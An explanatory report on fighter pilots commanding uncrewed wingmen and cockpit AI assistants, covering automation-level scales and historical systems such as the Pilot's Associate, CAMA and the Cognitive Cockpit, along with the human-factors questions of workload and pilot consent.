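# The Fighter Pilot as Mission Commander of AI Assistants and Uncrewed Wingmen

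## What the pilot is being asked to command

A mission commander sets the goals of a group of aircraft, assigns their tasks and answers for the result. In a fighter squadron, the commander usually leads other pilots from inside one of the aircraft. Several air forces now want the same pilot to lead uncrewed aircraft, and want cockpit software to take over enough of the pilot's current work to make the new job manageable. This arrangement, in which crewed and uncrewed aircraft share a mission commanded from a crewed aircraft, is usually called crewed-uncrewed teaming. In older sources it appears as manned-unmanned teaming, or MUM-T.

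An uncrewed wingman is a combat aircraft that flies in a team with a crewed fighter. Americans call it a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), and the French, Germans and Spaniards call theirs a remote carrier. Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026) describes the CCA as a jet-powered, semi-autonomous aircraft that extends the sensors and weapons of crewed fighters such as the F-35 and takes on risks that pilots would otherwise face.

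The US Air Force wants CCAs largely to increase the size of its fleet. Roza reports in *What it might be like for Air Force fighter pilots to command* that the service is short of pilots, and that experts doubt it has enough crewed aircraft to absorb the losses of a war with China or Russia. The service estimates that a CCA costs about $20 million before its mission equipment, according to Defense Daily's *USAF Discussing CCA, Increment 2 Attributes*. Air Chief Marshal Sir Harv Smyth, head of the Royal Air Force, expects the change to go further. He has written that the fighter Britain is developing with Italy and Japan is "perhaps the last crewed fighter we will ever build". According to AVweb's summary of his view, people would then direct autonomous systems, set limits on them and stay accountable for their use.

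### Four layers of work

The bottom layer of a fighter pilot's job is flying the aircraft: holding height, speed and formation, and not hitting the ground. Computers took over much of this decades ago. In a fly-by-wire fighter such as the F-16, the stick sends an electrical signal to a flight-control computer, which works out how to move the control surfaces and keeps the aircraft within safe limits. An autopilot can hold a course. Since 2014, American F-16s have also had a system that rolls the aircraft upright and pulls it up when it is about to hit the ground and the pilot has not reacted.

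At the next level up, the pilot runs the aircraft's systems, meaning the radar, radios, fuel, jammers and displays. These are only partly automated. The engine's computer meters fuel automatically, but the pilot still has to monitor and control a great deal by hand. The historian Peter Aleshire, whom Roza quotes, called the flood of information the hardest thing about flying the F-16. He counted 20 pieces of information on the head-up display (the glass screen in the pilot's line of sight) and about 16 choices for the thumb on the stick, along with constant radio chatter.

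The pilot also has to fight, which means finding other aircraft, identifying them, deciding whether to attack, getting into position and surviving any counterattack. Machines do parts of this, but in squadron service the pilot still makes the judgements. A modern missile guides itself after launch, and the fighter's computer shows when a target is within range. In August 2020 a computer program beat an Air Force F-16 pilot in all five simulated dogfights of a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

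Leading other aircraft is the top layer. The leader of a four-aircraft flight decides who searches where, who takes which target and when to return. A human wingman needs few words for this because both pilots have learned the same tactics. Steve Fino, a former F-15C pilot working on autonomy at Raytheon, told The War Zone in 2022 that this should make voice commands to drones fairly easy, since a tactics manual already defines the vocabulary. He conceded that an excited pilot in a dogfight may not use the exact terms. A trained human can often guess what the leader meant, but software has to do the same or take up the leader's time by asking.

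The new concepts would use better cockpit software to reduce work in the two middle layers, but would add work to the top one. How much they add depends on what kind of subordinate the wingman is. Fino's colleague Jason Clark wanted commanding drones to take no more effort than talking to human wingmen does now, which would keep the pilot a flight leader. In the same War Zone article, Lockheed Martin envisioned drones that mostly direct themselves in the background and refer only certain tactical questions to the pilot. That would make the pilot a manager of exceptions, a role that sounds lighter but requires understanding a situation just when it has become difficult.

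Either way, this is a lot to ask of someone who is also flying a fighter. Britt Hurst of the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, a former F-15C pilot, told Roza that he could not say how many years it takes to turn a trained fighter pilot into "essentially an air battle manager".

### The assistant in the cockpit and the software in the wingman

Two different kinds of software are called "AI" in this field. One is the cockpit assistant, which runs inside the fighter. It interprets the situation and advises the pilot, or acts for the pilot within agreed limits. In a mock cockpit at a 2022 trade conference, Collins showed one such program, which uses the known threats and the available aircraft and weapons to compute the odds of completing the mission.

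Autonomy software on board the uncrewed wingman flies it. The pilot assigns a task, such as "search this area", and the software turns it into headings, altitudes and sensor settings.

The difference between an AI assistant and an uncrewed wingman matters most when something breaks. A pilot whose assistant fails loses its advice and goes back to doing the work by hand. But when a wingman loses its radio link, its software must continue the last task, wait, or return to base without human input.

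The US Air Force buys the wingman's software separately from the aircraft. The service's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* lists six companies in a six-year pool for this "mission autonomy". Three of them (Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI) are competing first, and the service plans to pick a main supplier by summer 2027. A government-owned software architecture lets it move any supplier's program from one airframe to another. Pilots will therefore find the airframe a poor guide to a wingman's behaviour, because different aircraft may react alike and an update may change how an aircraft reacts.

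### Workload, situation awareness and supervisory control

Workload is the share of a pilot's limited mental capacity that the current tasks demand. It changes during a flight. Hurst lists factors that affect it, including whether the pilot has eaten, whether someone is talking on the radio and whether a fight is going on. A display that works well on the way to the target may therefore be useless ten minutes later.

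Situation awareness is knowing what is around the aircraft, what it means and what will happen next. A pilot may see a symbol on the map, recognise it as an enemy fighter and predict that it will be within missile range in two minutes. A pilot who only sees the symbol has little warning of the threat.

Designers want automation to lower workload and raise situation awareness, but it can lower both, because people learn a good deal about a situation by working on it.

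This is the long-standing problem of supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for a machine, watches it carry them out and steps in when necessary. Brooks and Sheridan, in *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, built a remotely operated system that worked this way. The human operator dealt with the unpredictable parts of a task, and the machine did the well-defined subtasks under supervision. Air forces want a similar division of labour between pilot and wingman. But Kaber and Endsley, in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, class supervisory control as "out-of-the-loop" performance, because the supervisor has to judge whether to intervene, spot the critical event, or accept or reject what the computer does without taking part in the process.

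### One radar contact, ten levels and four functions

When an unknown aircraft appears on radar 100 kilometres away, a person or a machine must decide what to do about it. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) introduced a ten-step scale for dividing such decisions between human and computer. The paper dealt with remotely operated undersea machines, but the scale spread to nearly every field that uses automation. The table gives the steps roughly as later writers have worded them.

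| Level | What the computer does | The radar contact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The pilot works out alone what to do |
| 2 | Lists all the options | The display shows: keep watching, send a wingman to look, intercept, turn away |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few | The display shows two of these |
| 4 | Recommends one | The display shows "send a wingman to look" |
| 5 | Carries out the recommendation if the human approves | The wingman goes once the pilot presses "accept" |
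| 6 | Acts unless the human vetoes it in time | The wingman goes in ten seconds unless the pilot cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | The wingman goes and a message appears |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human on request | The wingman goes; the pilot learns why by asking |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if its own rules call for it | The wingman goes; the pilot may or may not hear of it |
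| 10 | Acts alone and ignores the human | The wingman goes, and the pilot has no say |

The step from level five to level six deserves more attention than its size suggests, because if the pilot is too busy to answer, the action now goes ahead instead of stopping.

A single number, however, hides differences between the parts of a task. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four functions, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. For the radar contact, acquiring means sweeping the sky and registering an echo, which a radar does almost unaided. Analysing means comparing the echo with data from other sensors, checking for a reply to an identification signal, and concluding that the aircraft is probably hostile. Deciding means making the choice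 in the table. Acting means sending the wingman or guiding a missile. An air force can automate acquiring and acting almost completely and still leave the decision at level one.

A pilot who approves an interception because the display shows "hostile" is relying on a machine's analysis and may have no time to check it, so the approval does not amount to full human control. How much control it gives the pilot depends on how accurate the label is and whether the pilot can see what it is based on.

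There is still some evidence for keeping the pilot involved. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) tested 12 pilots in a simulator under manual control, partial automation and full automation. In the partial condition, the computer located and identified the target and the pilot controlled weapon release. Pilots made the largest tracking errors under manual control, but they responded faster to a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. These results favour leaving weapon release to the pilot on performance grounds, apart from any legal or ethical reasons. However, the experiment was small, and a pilot who responds quickly can still approve a target the computer has misidentified.

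Jamieson and Skraaning question whether levels of automation predict how people will perform or help anyone design a highly automated system. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than he expected. The levels are useful for stating precisely who does what, but trials are needed to show whether a pilot can cope with that division of work.

### A patrol with two wingmen

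In a hypothetical mission, a pilot and two uncrewed wingmen, Scout and Archer, guard a radar surveillance aircraft. Scout carries a radar and a camera. Archer carries air-to-air missiles and a simpler camera. Before take-off, planners load the patrol area, the borders that neither wingman may cross and the height bands that keep the aircraft apart.

On station, the pilot orders Scout to search the northern half of the area and Archer to stay fifteen kilometres behind the fighter. The autonomy software in each wingman plans its route and keeps its distance from the other aircraft, so the pilot doesn't steer either wingman. The fighter is on autopilot, and the pilot watches the map.

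Scout's radar picks up an aircraft flying south and sends the report to the fighter. The cockpit assistant matches it with a faint echo on the fighter's own radar, draws one symbol for both, and marks it "unknown" because the aircraft has not answered an identification signal. The assistant recommends sending Scout closer to take a look. The pilot accepts, which is level five on the scale, and Scout's software works out the approach.

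Halfway there, Scout's camera fails. The assistant recommends sending Archer instead. This makes some sense, since Archer has a working camera, but the pilot refuses. Archer's missiles are there to protect the surveillance aircraft, and the stranger could be a decoy meant to draw them away. The pilot tells Scout to circle where it is, moves Archer next to the surveillance aircraft and flies north to look in person.

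For the next three minutes the pilot is flying, identifying and leading at the same time. A correct message that Archer is running low on fuel sits unread on a working display for ninety seconds because the pilot has no attention left for it.

The unidentified aircraft is an enemy fighter, and it turns towards the surveillance aircraft. The assistant shows that Archer has the better shot. The rules of this imaginary patrol require the pilot's consent before any missile is fired. The pilot consents, and Archer's software flies the aircraft into position and fires a missile, which guides itself after launch.

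Collins gave Roza a rougher version of this at the 2022 conference, with six simulated wingmen called "Minion" and orders to jam an air-defence site and destroy a missile launcher. When Minion 2 could no longer jam, Hurst used a touchscreen to put it in a holding pattern and gave the job to Minion 4. Minion 5 then could not drop its bombs. Enemy fire destroyed Minions 3 and 4, and a cyberattack disabled the weapons on the pilot's own aircraft. The sales demonstration measured nothing, but its designers evidently expected much of the pilot's job to be reassigning work as aircraft fail. How many wingmen one person can handle under those conditions has to be tested. In 2022 The War Zone reported that the Air Force was aiming for up to five.

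### The programmes in December 2026

The aircraft that would give pilots this job are at very different stages. France, Germany and Spain had planned a joint fighter, remote carriers and a "combat cloud" (a network linking aircraft, drones and other military platforms) under the Future Combat Air System (FCAS). Germany and France dropped the joint fighter in June 2026 (Rinke, *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*, 2026). President Macron confirmed in July that cooperation on the cloud would continue (UA.News, *Pistorius links FCAS collapse to disputes among industrial partners*). In October the French air force chief told parliament that France must "absolutely continue" the cloud work (Defense News, *France to go it alone on next-gen combat aircraft after FCAS collapse*, 2026). These are statements of intent, and the existing FCAS contracts run out this year (Sprenger, *German,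 Spanish FCAS companies rally to preserve breakthrough fighter tech*, 2026). Britain, Italy and Japan are still designing their fighter, which is due in service from 2035 under the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP). Edgewing's *Next stage of trinational fighter jet programme takes off with £4.6bn contract* (2026) announced an 18-month contract on 3 July to finish the concept and assessment phase and continue detailed design. The United States is already buying wingmen. In June its air force ordered General Atomics' FQ-42A and Anduril's FQ-44A into production, initially for air-to-air combat. It wants more than 150 collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) by the end of the decade, 500 by 2032 and about 1,000 eventually.

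## The first cockpit assistants: Pilot's Associate and CAMA

In February 1986, DARPA and the US Air Force began the Pilot's Associate, a software project meant to help the pilot of a single-seat fighter make decisions. The work lasted until 1992, according to *A UAV Pilot's Associate* (2009). *The Pilot's Associate* (1987) says DARPA also wanted a hard problem for testing the research it was already funding on speech processing, parallel computers and expert systems.

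An expert system applies rules that programmers took from specialists, such as "if a missile radar appears near the route, check the route". Unlike most of what people now call AI, it does not learn from data.

Lockheed and McDonnell Aircraft built separate versions of the Pilot's Associate, with Lockheed concentrating on air-to-air combat and McDonnell on attacking ground targets. *Pilot's Associate* (Banks and Lizza, 1991) describes the common design as two assessors, two planners and a pilot interface. Situation assessment tracked threats and targets outside the aircraft, while system status monitored fuel, sensors and weapons on board. Mission planning worked out the route, and tactics planning dealt with immediate threats. The pilot-vehicle interface chose what to display, which required an estimate of what the pilot was trying to do.

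### Working out what the pilot wants

A pilot in a fight has no time to type in a change of plan, so the software had to infer it from how the pilot used the controls. Lockheed's team used a plan-goal graph, a diagram in which goals and plans alternate from top to bottom. A broad goal such as "survive" is at the top. The plans below it are ways to achieve that goal, such as evading a missile or jamming its radar. Each plan has smaller goals, and the bottom level consists of things the pilot can physically do, such as turning, changing the radar mode or selecting a weapon.

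When the pilot does one of these things, the software searches upwards from that action for a chain of plans and goals that connects it to something the pilot is already pursuing. If it finds one, it treats the action as explained and the matching plan as active. If it finds none, the pilot has either changed plans or made a mistake.

A pilot who turns sharply away from an enemy fighter may be planning to escape, to lure the enemy towards a wingman, or to go home because fuel is low. Only the pilot's next few actions will distinguish these plans. Good pilots also try to do things the enemy hasn't thought of, and the graph may not include these because it contains only the plans its designers thought of.

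When three Air Force officers, Carl Lizza, Sheila Banks and Michael Whelan, presented McDonnell's version at a NATO symposium in Lisbon, an engineer in the audience asked, "What about pilot creativity?" The reply was that the pilot is in charge and should never have to lead the computer. When the software can't tell what the pilot is doing, it should give what support it can and otherwise stay silent until it can tell again. AGARD, NATO's aerospace research group, published the exchange in the symposium proceedings, *Machine Intelligence for Aerospace Electronic Systems* (1991).

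McDonnell used a related structure, a network of tasks. Each task carried rules for when it was appropriate, how to do it and what could go wrong. If an event broke an assumption behind the current plan (an "exception"), the software handled it within the task concerned if it could, and otherwise passed it up to a more general task. Pilots had described their missions step by step and listed the information they needed for each step, so the interface could match its displays to the active tasks.

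### A missile site appears

McDonnell's February 1989 demonstration shows how the parts worked together. A simulated aircraft with an F-15's capabilities is flying at 450 knots, 200 feet above the ground, to attack a column of tanks. Soon after it crosses the front line, the search radar of an unknown surface-to-air missile site comes on near the planned route.

Situation assessment works out from the sensor data whether the radar is searching or already tracking the aircraft, how soon the aircraft will come within the missile's reach, and when the site could first fire. A spatial database compares the missile's coverage with the route and flags the dangerous segments. The planner then chooses a response based largely on distance, planning a new route around a distant site but first getting the aircraft out of range if the site is close.

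This one is far enough away to avoid. The planner searches a "danger map", which scores each point by the lethality of the known missile sites and whether hills hide the aircraft from them. A coarse search picks waypoints and a finer one fills in the path between them. Another routine then adjusts speed and fuel so the aircraft still arrives on time.

The new route appears on the display, and the pilot can fly it or fly a different one. During the flight, a monitor compares fuel, speed and position with the plan, so the software can detect when the pilot has overridden it. In 1989 the software could do little in response, because its design allowed for a function to replan the mission after such a deviation, but the designers had not yet written it.

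Later in the scenario, just after the pilot launches a missile at the tanks, a second site appears, this time close by. The planner changes only the affected part of the route. The display marks the most dangerous site and shows when the aircraft is within that site's firing range. The pilot uses the terrain picture to escape.

### Two hours for one minute

Eight months earlier, at Demonstration 2 in June 1988, the same software took about two hours to process one minute of simulated flight, and the team could show only one of six planned mission segments running on fully integrated software.

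McDonnell had designed its system for a computer with a very large number of parallel processors, in keeping with DARPA's hope that the project would create demand for such machines. The team had only six specialised workstations and a small minicomputer. To imitate a parallel machine, its engineers broke the system's knowledge into tiny rules and made every module wait for the others at each step. In their AGARD paper, Lizza, Banks and Whelan call the reason for the slowness "almost painfully obvious". They also write of the demonstration's "resounding success", which cannot refer to McDonnell's running times but may refer to Lockheed's half of the programme.

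The engineers rebuilt most of the system in five months. They used larger rules, let the modules run independently and replaced some of the AI tools with ordinary code. Their target for February 1989 was to run no more than ten times slower than real time, but the rebuilt system ran in real time. It did so in a full cockpit inside a 12-metre dome with a projected view of the outside world. The three officers cautioned that the system status module only monitored fuel, that the team had prepared the danger map before the flight because it took several minutes to compute, and that the mission covered only the first three segments.

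Demonstration 3, in October 1990, used a simulated F/A-18. By then, DARPA had told the contractors to stop designing for hypothetical computers and aim for a real aircraft. The software now updated the danger map during flight and could handle enemy aircraft, failed sensors and a second friendly fighter, but it still lacked the depth for "a fully robust system". The team had designed one function to estimate what the pilot was aware of and another to catch pilot errors, but left both out of the demonstration.

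A side project studied what the software should do when events come faster than it can process them, since even a perfect escape route is useless after the missile has hit. Its prototype ranked jobs by urgency and importance, then gave the best answer it could when there was time and an acceptable one when there wasn't. This is probably the most durable idea in the McDonnell work, because faster processors don't remove the problem.

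The officers reported running times and functions but no pilot ratings. The last test, a real-time trial with a person in the loop, was due in 1992.

No fighter entered service with the Pilot's Associate. Edward Gliatti of the Air Force's Wright Laboratory, who evaluated the Lisbon symposium for AGARD, reported that none of the pilot aids presented there yet ran in real time on computers that could go into an aircraft, and that nobody had a good way of proving the aids worked. At the same meeting, W. G. Semple of British Aerospace explained why such proof was difficult. The program that applies the rules may be predictable by itself, but its interaction with a large body of rules isn't always, so engineers may be unable to verify the whole system. Gliatti added that designers would have to introduce such aids gradually to win pilots' confidence. These judgements predate the final demonstration,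 so they better explain why the system could not be installed in 1991 than why it was not installed later.

### The Army tries it in a helicopter

In *Rotorcraft Applications of DARPA's Pilot's Associate*, Merkel (1987) considered how the technology might work in a helicopter. The US Army took up the idea with an $80 million research contract for the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, which Boeing led. An attack helicopter has a crew of two and spends much of its time close to the ground, where enemies can appear from behind a ridge.

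*User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (Miller and Hannen, 1999) describes the Cockpit Information Manager, the part that pilots noticed most. It kept a running model of what the crew was doing and arranged the cockpit displays to suit, without a request from the crew. When the crew met an unexpected enemy, the manager could swap the navigation page for a sensor page, remove route markings from the map, add the enemy's weapon ranges and zoom in. It placed pop-up windows where they would cover the least important symbols.

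The trigger was often a sensor report. Sensors can miss things such as small-arms fire, so the software also compared the crew's behaviour with templates of known tasks. If the pilot began to manoeuvre evasively, swing the gun round and talk on the radio, the software inferred that the crew was under attack and switched to the task the Army calls "actions on contact".

Earlier associate systems did not show pilots such conclusions. In this one, four small lit buttons on each pilot's panel showed the software's estimate of the current mission phase, the pilot's main task, the copilot's main task and its own main task. A pilot could correct an estimate by pressing its button. The design let pilots check the software's estimates at a glance, and it is one of the best ideas in this line of work.

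Boeing tested the system in a full-mission simulator in February and March 1998 with four two-pilot crews. Each pilot first had about 14 hours of classroom instruction and 11 hours in the simulator. Each crew then flew 14 short scenarios and four full missions of an hour or more, half of each with the associate and half without. Both conditions included the same advanced sensors, radios and targeting equipment, so the comparison measured what the associate added to an already modern cockpit.

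After the final missions the pilots rated their workload on the TLX, a standard questionnaire with a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 57 without the associate and 46 with it, a statistically significant difference. The rating for time pressure fell from 62 to 46. The pilots' ratings of their own performance on the same questionnaire did not change significantly. But on separate questions about particular mission tasks, they rated their effectiveness about half a point higher with the associate, on a five-point scale.

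Intent inference was useful, but its errors were noticeable. Pilots said the software "frequently" switched to actions on contact when it should, and rated false alarms between "seldom" and "now and then". One planned correction was to prevent the switch during a deliberate attack, presumably because crews act much the same way whether they planned the fight or met the enemy unexpectedly. This is the same problem as the ambiguous turn, in a different aircraft.

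The pilots could switch off any of the display functions before or during a full mission, but all eight left everything on. Miller and Hannen took this as a sign of trust. The result is encouraging, but the sample was small, and both worked for the companies that built the system and had not yet analysed the objective performance data. More importantly for a future mission commander, the simulator version inferred intent for only one task and left out the function that would have divided tasks between the crew and the machine.

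The system flew in a modified Apache in October 1998 (Boeing, 1998). In July 1999, Boeing (1999) reported more than 90 flight hours and acknowledged that the technology needed further tests before the Army could field it. By October, Boeing (1999) reported more than 91 sorties in two months at Yuma, Arizona. These figures show that the equipment worked in a real helicopter, but they are little evidence of whether it made crews better at their job.

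The Army intended to use the associate. Lopez reported in Flight International the following year that the Army would install it in rebuilt Apaches under a later production contract. StrategyPage's *Information Warfare* (2004) described the Army as "ready to install" it. Both described installation as a future step, and neither is evidence that a squadron ever flew with it.

Lopez also described using the associate with uncrewed aircraft, an idea that looks more important now than it did then. Boeing and DARPA were developing an uncrewed combat aircraft and planned to put the associate in its ground control station to help the operator plan routes and run the mission. Related software might go on board so the aircraft could respond immediately to a missile launch. Engineers had written the route planner for a pilot under fire and were now considering it as part of the aircraft's autonomy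 software.

### Germany's assistant and the pilot's mistakes

Reiner Onken's group at the University of the German Armed Forces in Munich came to cockpit assistants through work on flight safety. Its earlier system, CASSY, was for civil flying. The group developed a military successor, the Crew Assistant Military Aircraft (CAMA), for the German defence ministry with DaimlerChrysler Aerospace, the avionics company ESG and the German aerospace centre DLR. CAMA was meant for transport aircraft, which may fly along a civil airway for an hour and then drop to low level to deliver cargo among enemy missile sites.

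Lenz and Onken (2000), in *Pilot's assistant in tactical transport missions*, argue that adding conventional automation makes flying safer only up to a point. Beyond that point, the automatic functions interact in ways the crew cannot follow, and safety may fall. They cite accidents involving modern airliners as evidence. Their remedy is an assistant that understands the situation roughly as a crew member would.

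Two requirements that Onken set out for CASSY in 1993 guided the design. The assistant must first direct the crew's attention to the most urgent task. If the crew is still overloaded, it must automatically turn the situation into one that the crew can handle normally. Taken literally, the second requirement would let the machine act without being asked.

CAMA used two models to determine what a crew should be doing at each moment. The first, based on flight manuals and air traffic rules, described how any competent pilot would fly the current segment. The second adapted to the individual pilot's habits so that harmless quirks would not set off warnings.

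When the pilot's actions differed from these models, the software used the mission goals and flight plan to classify the difference as an error or as intentional. It warned the crew of errors and proposed corrections. If the difference was intentional, it changed its own plan to match the pilot's without notifying the crew.

When the flight plan calls for a left turn and the pilot flies straight on, the assistant has to judge whether the pilot meant to. If there is a thunderstorm to the left, the pilot is probably avoiding it, and the assistant should plan a new route from there. If the sky is clear, the pilot has probably missed the turn and needs a warning. An unnecessary warning about a deliberate detour annoys the pilot for a moment. Treating a missed turn as deliberate is more serious, because the assistant then adapts its plan to the mistake, and the pilot loses the only check that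 might have caught it.

CAMA's responses became stronger as the need grew. It first adjusted its picture silently, then warned the pilot on the screen and by voice, then proposed an action or a complete new route. In dangerous terrain, it checked every path the aircraft could physically fly and generated an escape manoeuvre along with the warning. In the simulator, it could also move the controls, but only when the pilot asked, whereas the F-16's automatic recovery system does so without a request from the pilot.

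Its low-level planner resembled McDonnell's. Within a few seconds, it used missile sites, terrain and aircraft performance to calculate a minimum-risk route, which the crew could accept, modify or reject.

Ten German Air Force transport pilots flew with CAMA in the Munich simulator in November 1997 and May 1998. Each pilot flew a full mission three times. The mission consisted of take-off, a flight through busy airspace, a low-level run past missile sites to a drop zone, and the return. The researchers added bad weather, crossing traffic, closed landing sites and changes of destination to keep the workload realistic.

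The pilots needed little time to learn the system. They rated it from one to seven on points such as whether they had understood its actions and whether it had made them aware of their own mistakes. Lenz and Onken report that the pilots thought it improved safety, mission efficiency and their chances of survival, but describe no comparison flights without CAMA. These results are therefore the pilots' opinions, not measurements of its effect. Boeing's trial was small, but it is stronger evidence because the same crews flew with and without the associate.

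CAMA then flew in March 2000 aboard ATTAS, DLR's experimental aircraft, with experienced air force transport pilots. The flights covered airways and low-level segments, and the team called them successful but gave no figures. Axel Schulte, who worked with Onken on assistants for tactical missions, later applied the Munich approach to pilots commanding drones.

### Acting before the pilot asks

Everyone involved agreed that the pilot is in charge. They disagreed, more quietly, about when the pilot has to give consent.

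In the American systems, much of the consent came before take-off. McDonnell's software could carry out actions that someone had already authorised for automation. In the Army's system, the crew explicitly approved a set of permitted ways to divide the work on each task before the mission, and could mark one as preferred. For example, the copilot might write the report on a newly sighted enemy, the software might write it and wait for the copilot's approval, or the software might write and send it alone. These options correspond roughly to levels one, five and seven on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. During the mission, the software would choose among the approved options according to how busy the crew members were.

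CAMA required the pilot's consent at the moment of action. It could interrupt, warn and recommend, but the pilot had to accept a route before it became the plan and had to request any movement of the controls. This is probably the safer arrangement in a transport aircraft with a few seconds to spare. It is less attractive for a fighter pilot with two wingmen and a missile on the way, because the assistant needs the pilot's attention when the pilot has the least to spare. Consent in advance avoids that problem, but it means trusting a decision made on the ground, before anyone knew what the situation would be.

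Boeing's trial might have settled part of this, but task sharing was the one function it left out. The eight pilots accepted a machine that rearranged their displays uninvited, but that finding is limited because display errors were easy to correct. When the software wrongly classified the situation as a fight, the crew got an unwanted map and had to press a button. It is harder to take back a radio message or recall a wingman that has already flown into range of a missile site. A rate of false alarms that was tolerable for displays could be unacceptable for those actions.

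The software also had little information about the pilot's condition. The Army's system estimated workload from the list of tasks the crew was doing, so its estimate was the same for a rested pilot and an exhausted one. In Lisbon a Dutch participant had asked whether the Pilot's Associate could monitor the pilot's own performance and warn of dangerous decisions. The reply was that its model of the pilot was rudimentary, that sensors for the pilot's condition would help, and that pilots were very sensitive about the subject. Britain's Cognitive Cockpit project later attached such sensors to the pilot.

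## The Cognitive Cockpit and systems that measure the pilot's workload

The Cognitive Cockpit was a single-seat fighter simulator with software that estimated the pilot's condition and adjusted its help to match. The UK Ministry of Defence funded the three-year project, and government researchers at Farnborough demonstrated the simulator in March 2001. Most of the team then moved to the company QinetiQ.

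From the late 1980s, researchers in aviation medicine wanted a "safety net" that would take control from a pilot who had blacked out under g-forces (the accelerations of hard turns) or no longer knew which way was up. *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition* (Taylor, Brown and Dickson, 2002) recalls that pilots worried about its reliability and tactical usefulness, and that overriding the pilot's authority "proved hard to sell". The Cognitive Cockpit grew out of this idea as a compromise. Its software would start helping earlier, while the pilot could still function, and only in ways the pilot had already accepted.

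This is a form of adaptive automation, which takes over or hands back tasks as the situation or the pilot's state changes. *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D’Alessandro and colleagues, 2024) contrasts it with static automation, such as an autopilot that stays in the mode the pilot selected, and with adaptable automation, which lets the pilot change the level of help. Adaptable automation keeps the pilot in charge but gives an overloaded pilot another task.

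### A pilot who misses the missile

The software had three main modules. The Cognition Monitor estimated the pilot's workload, alertness, stress and focus of attention. The Situation Assessment Support System monitored the aircraft, threats and mission progress, and recommended actions. The Tasking Interface Manager compared both sets of information with the mission plan, then determined what to display and which tasks the software should take over.

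Taylor and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional pilot, Dell, who is flying home at 450 knots after attacking an airfield when a missile site locates him. The software tries to release chaff, which confuses radar, but the dispenser fails and Dell looks down to restart it. The situation module then detects an approaching missile, and the Cognition Monitor detects that Dell's eyes are on the chaff controls. Together, these suggest he has missed the warning, so the software repeats it by voice and on his displays until he acknowledges it.

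A second missile then explodes close by and causes a fuel leak. While Dell studies possible routes to another airfield, he doesn't notice that he is losing height. Taylor and colleagues expected the brain and heart signals of a pilot in this condition to look normal, because the pilot doesn't know anything is wrong. The altitude reading reveals the problem. Sensors on the body may therefore help least with what the three authors consider the most dangerous kind of disorientation.

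An RAF test pilot repeatedly flew the combat part of this scenario in the simulator. The team had made the mission so hard that a pilot without the software would fail, so his success showed that the modules worked together but not how much they helped. The disorientation episode was added to the script later.

### Six levels, agreed before take-off

The team replaced Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation with six, which it called Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks (PACT). In the list below, the tasks at levels two to five come from Dell's mission, and those at the first two levels are illustrative.

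| PACT level | Division of work | A defensive task at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0, Commanded | The pilot does everything | The pilot restarts the failed chaff dispenser |
| 1, At Call | The software advises only on request | A route around the missile site appears when the pilot asks for one |
| 2, Advisory | The software advises and the pilot acts | The display prompts a turn across the radar's line of sight, and the pilot flies it |
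| 3, In Support | The software advises, then acts if the pilot authorises it | The software proposes jamming the radar and waits for approval |
| 4, Direct Support | The software announces an action and carries it out unless the pilot revokes it | The software releases chaff from a dwindling supply unless the pilot cancels |
| 5, Automatic | The software acts, and the pilot can interrupt | The software turns off the jammer at the end of the planned response |

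The change from level three to level four corresponds to the step from five to six on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the system stops waiting for approval and acts unless the person objects.

Before the flight, the pilot made a "contract" for each task that set its normal level and the conditions under which that level could change. Chaff release might start at level five but drop to level four when less than 30 percent of the chaff remained, because the pilot might want to save the rest. The pilot could also change levels in flight by voice, touchscreen or buttons on the stick and throttle.

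Like the task-sharing options in the Army's helicopter associate, a contract let the software act without asking an overloaded pilot for consent. It also let the software act when the pilot was disoriented and might give the wrong answer. The contract probably made changes less surprising, too.

Dell's flight suggests that some surprise would remain. After the fuel leak, the software raises jamming from level three to four because he seems to be struggling, but lowers missile-avoidance manoeuvres from three to two because fuel is short. Each change makes sense, and Dell can ask for the reason. The message he gets, "Reduced pilot capacity", is accurate, but he still has to keep track of several revised contracts while his capacity is reduced.

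### What the signals can show

The Cognition Monitor combined four sources, each of which leaves out something important: signals from the body, the pilot's behaviour, the pilot's own workload ratings and the state of the mission.

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the electrical activity of large groups of brain cells through electrodes on the scalp. The signal can change within a fraction of a second, and some patterns may indicate heavy visual and spatial work such as reading a map. An EEG doesn't show what the pilot is thinking about, and eye and jaw movements also produce electrical signals. In *Empathetic Avionics* (Adams, 2005), Blair Dickson of QinetiQ says that an expert doing a memory task may produce more activity than a novice in the frequency band linked to long-term memory. More activity can therefore indicate skill as well as strain.

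Heart rate usually rises under mental strain, and the intervals between beats become more even, which researchers measure as lower heart-rate variability. Both are fairly easy to record, though variability takes many beats to estimate. But fear, breathing, physical effort and g-forces also affect them, so a heart monitor can show that the pilot is under strain but not whether the cause is reading a map or making a high-g turn.

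Pupils widen slightly with mental effort and much more in dim light, so flying out of cloud into sunshine can hide the effect of effort. Gaze is a better indicator of attention than pupil size. An eye tracker can show that Dell never looked at the missile warning, but a pilot can look at a warning without understanding it.

A pilot's voice may become higher, louder or faster under strain, and the words may show what the pilot is working on. Taylor and colleagues treat reduced speech as one sign that a pilot is fighting disorientation, but silence is hard to interpret because pilots also go quiet when nothing is happening.

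Software can also compare the pilot's actions with a model of the tasks the mission requires and identify overdue ones, which a heart monitor cannot do. It cannot easily distinguish a forgotten task from one the pilot has deliberately postponed, much as CAMA had to determine whether a missed turn was a mistake. Like the Army's associate, it may also fail to detect fatigue. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Rauffet, 2021) therefore classifies workload from both physiological and behavioural data.

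### Closing the loop

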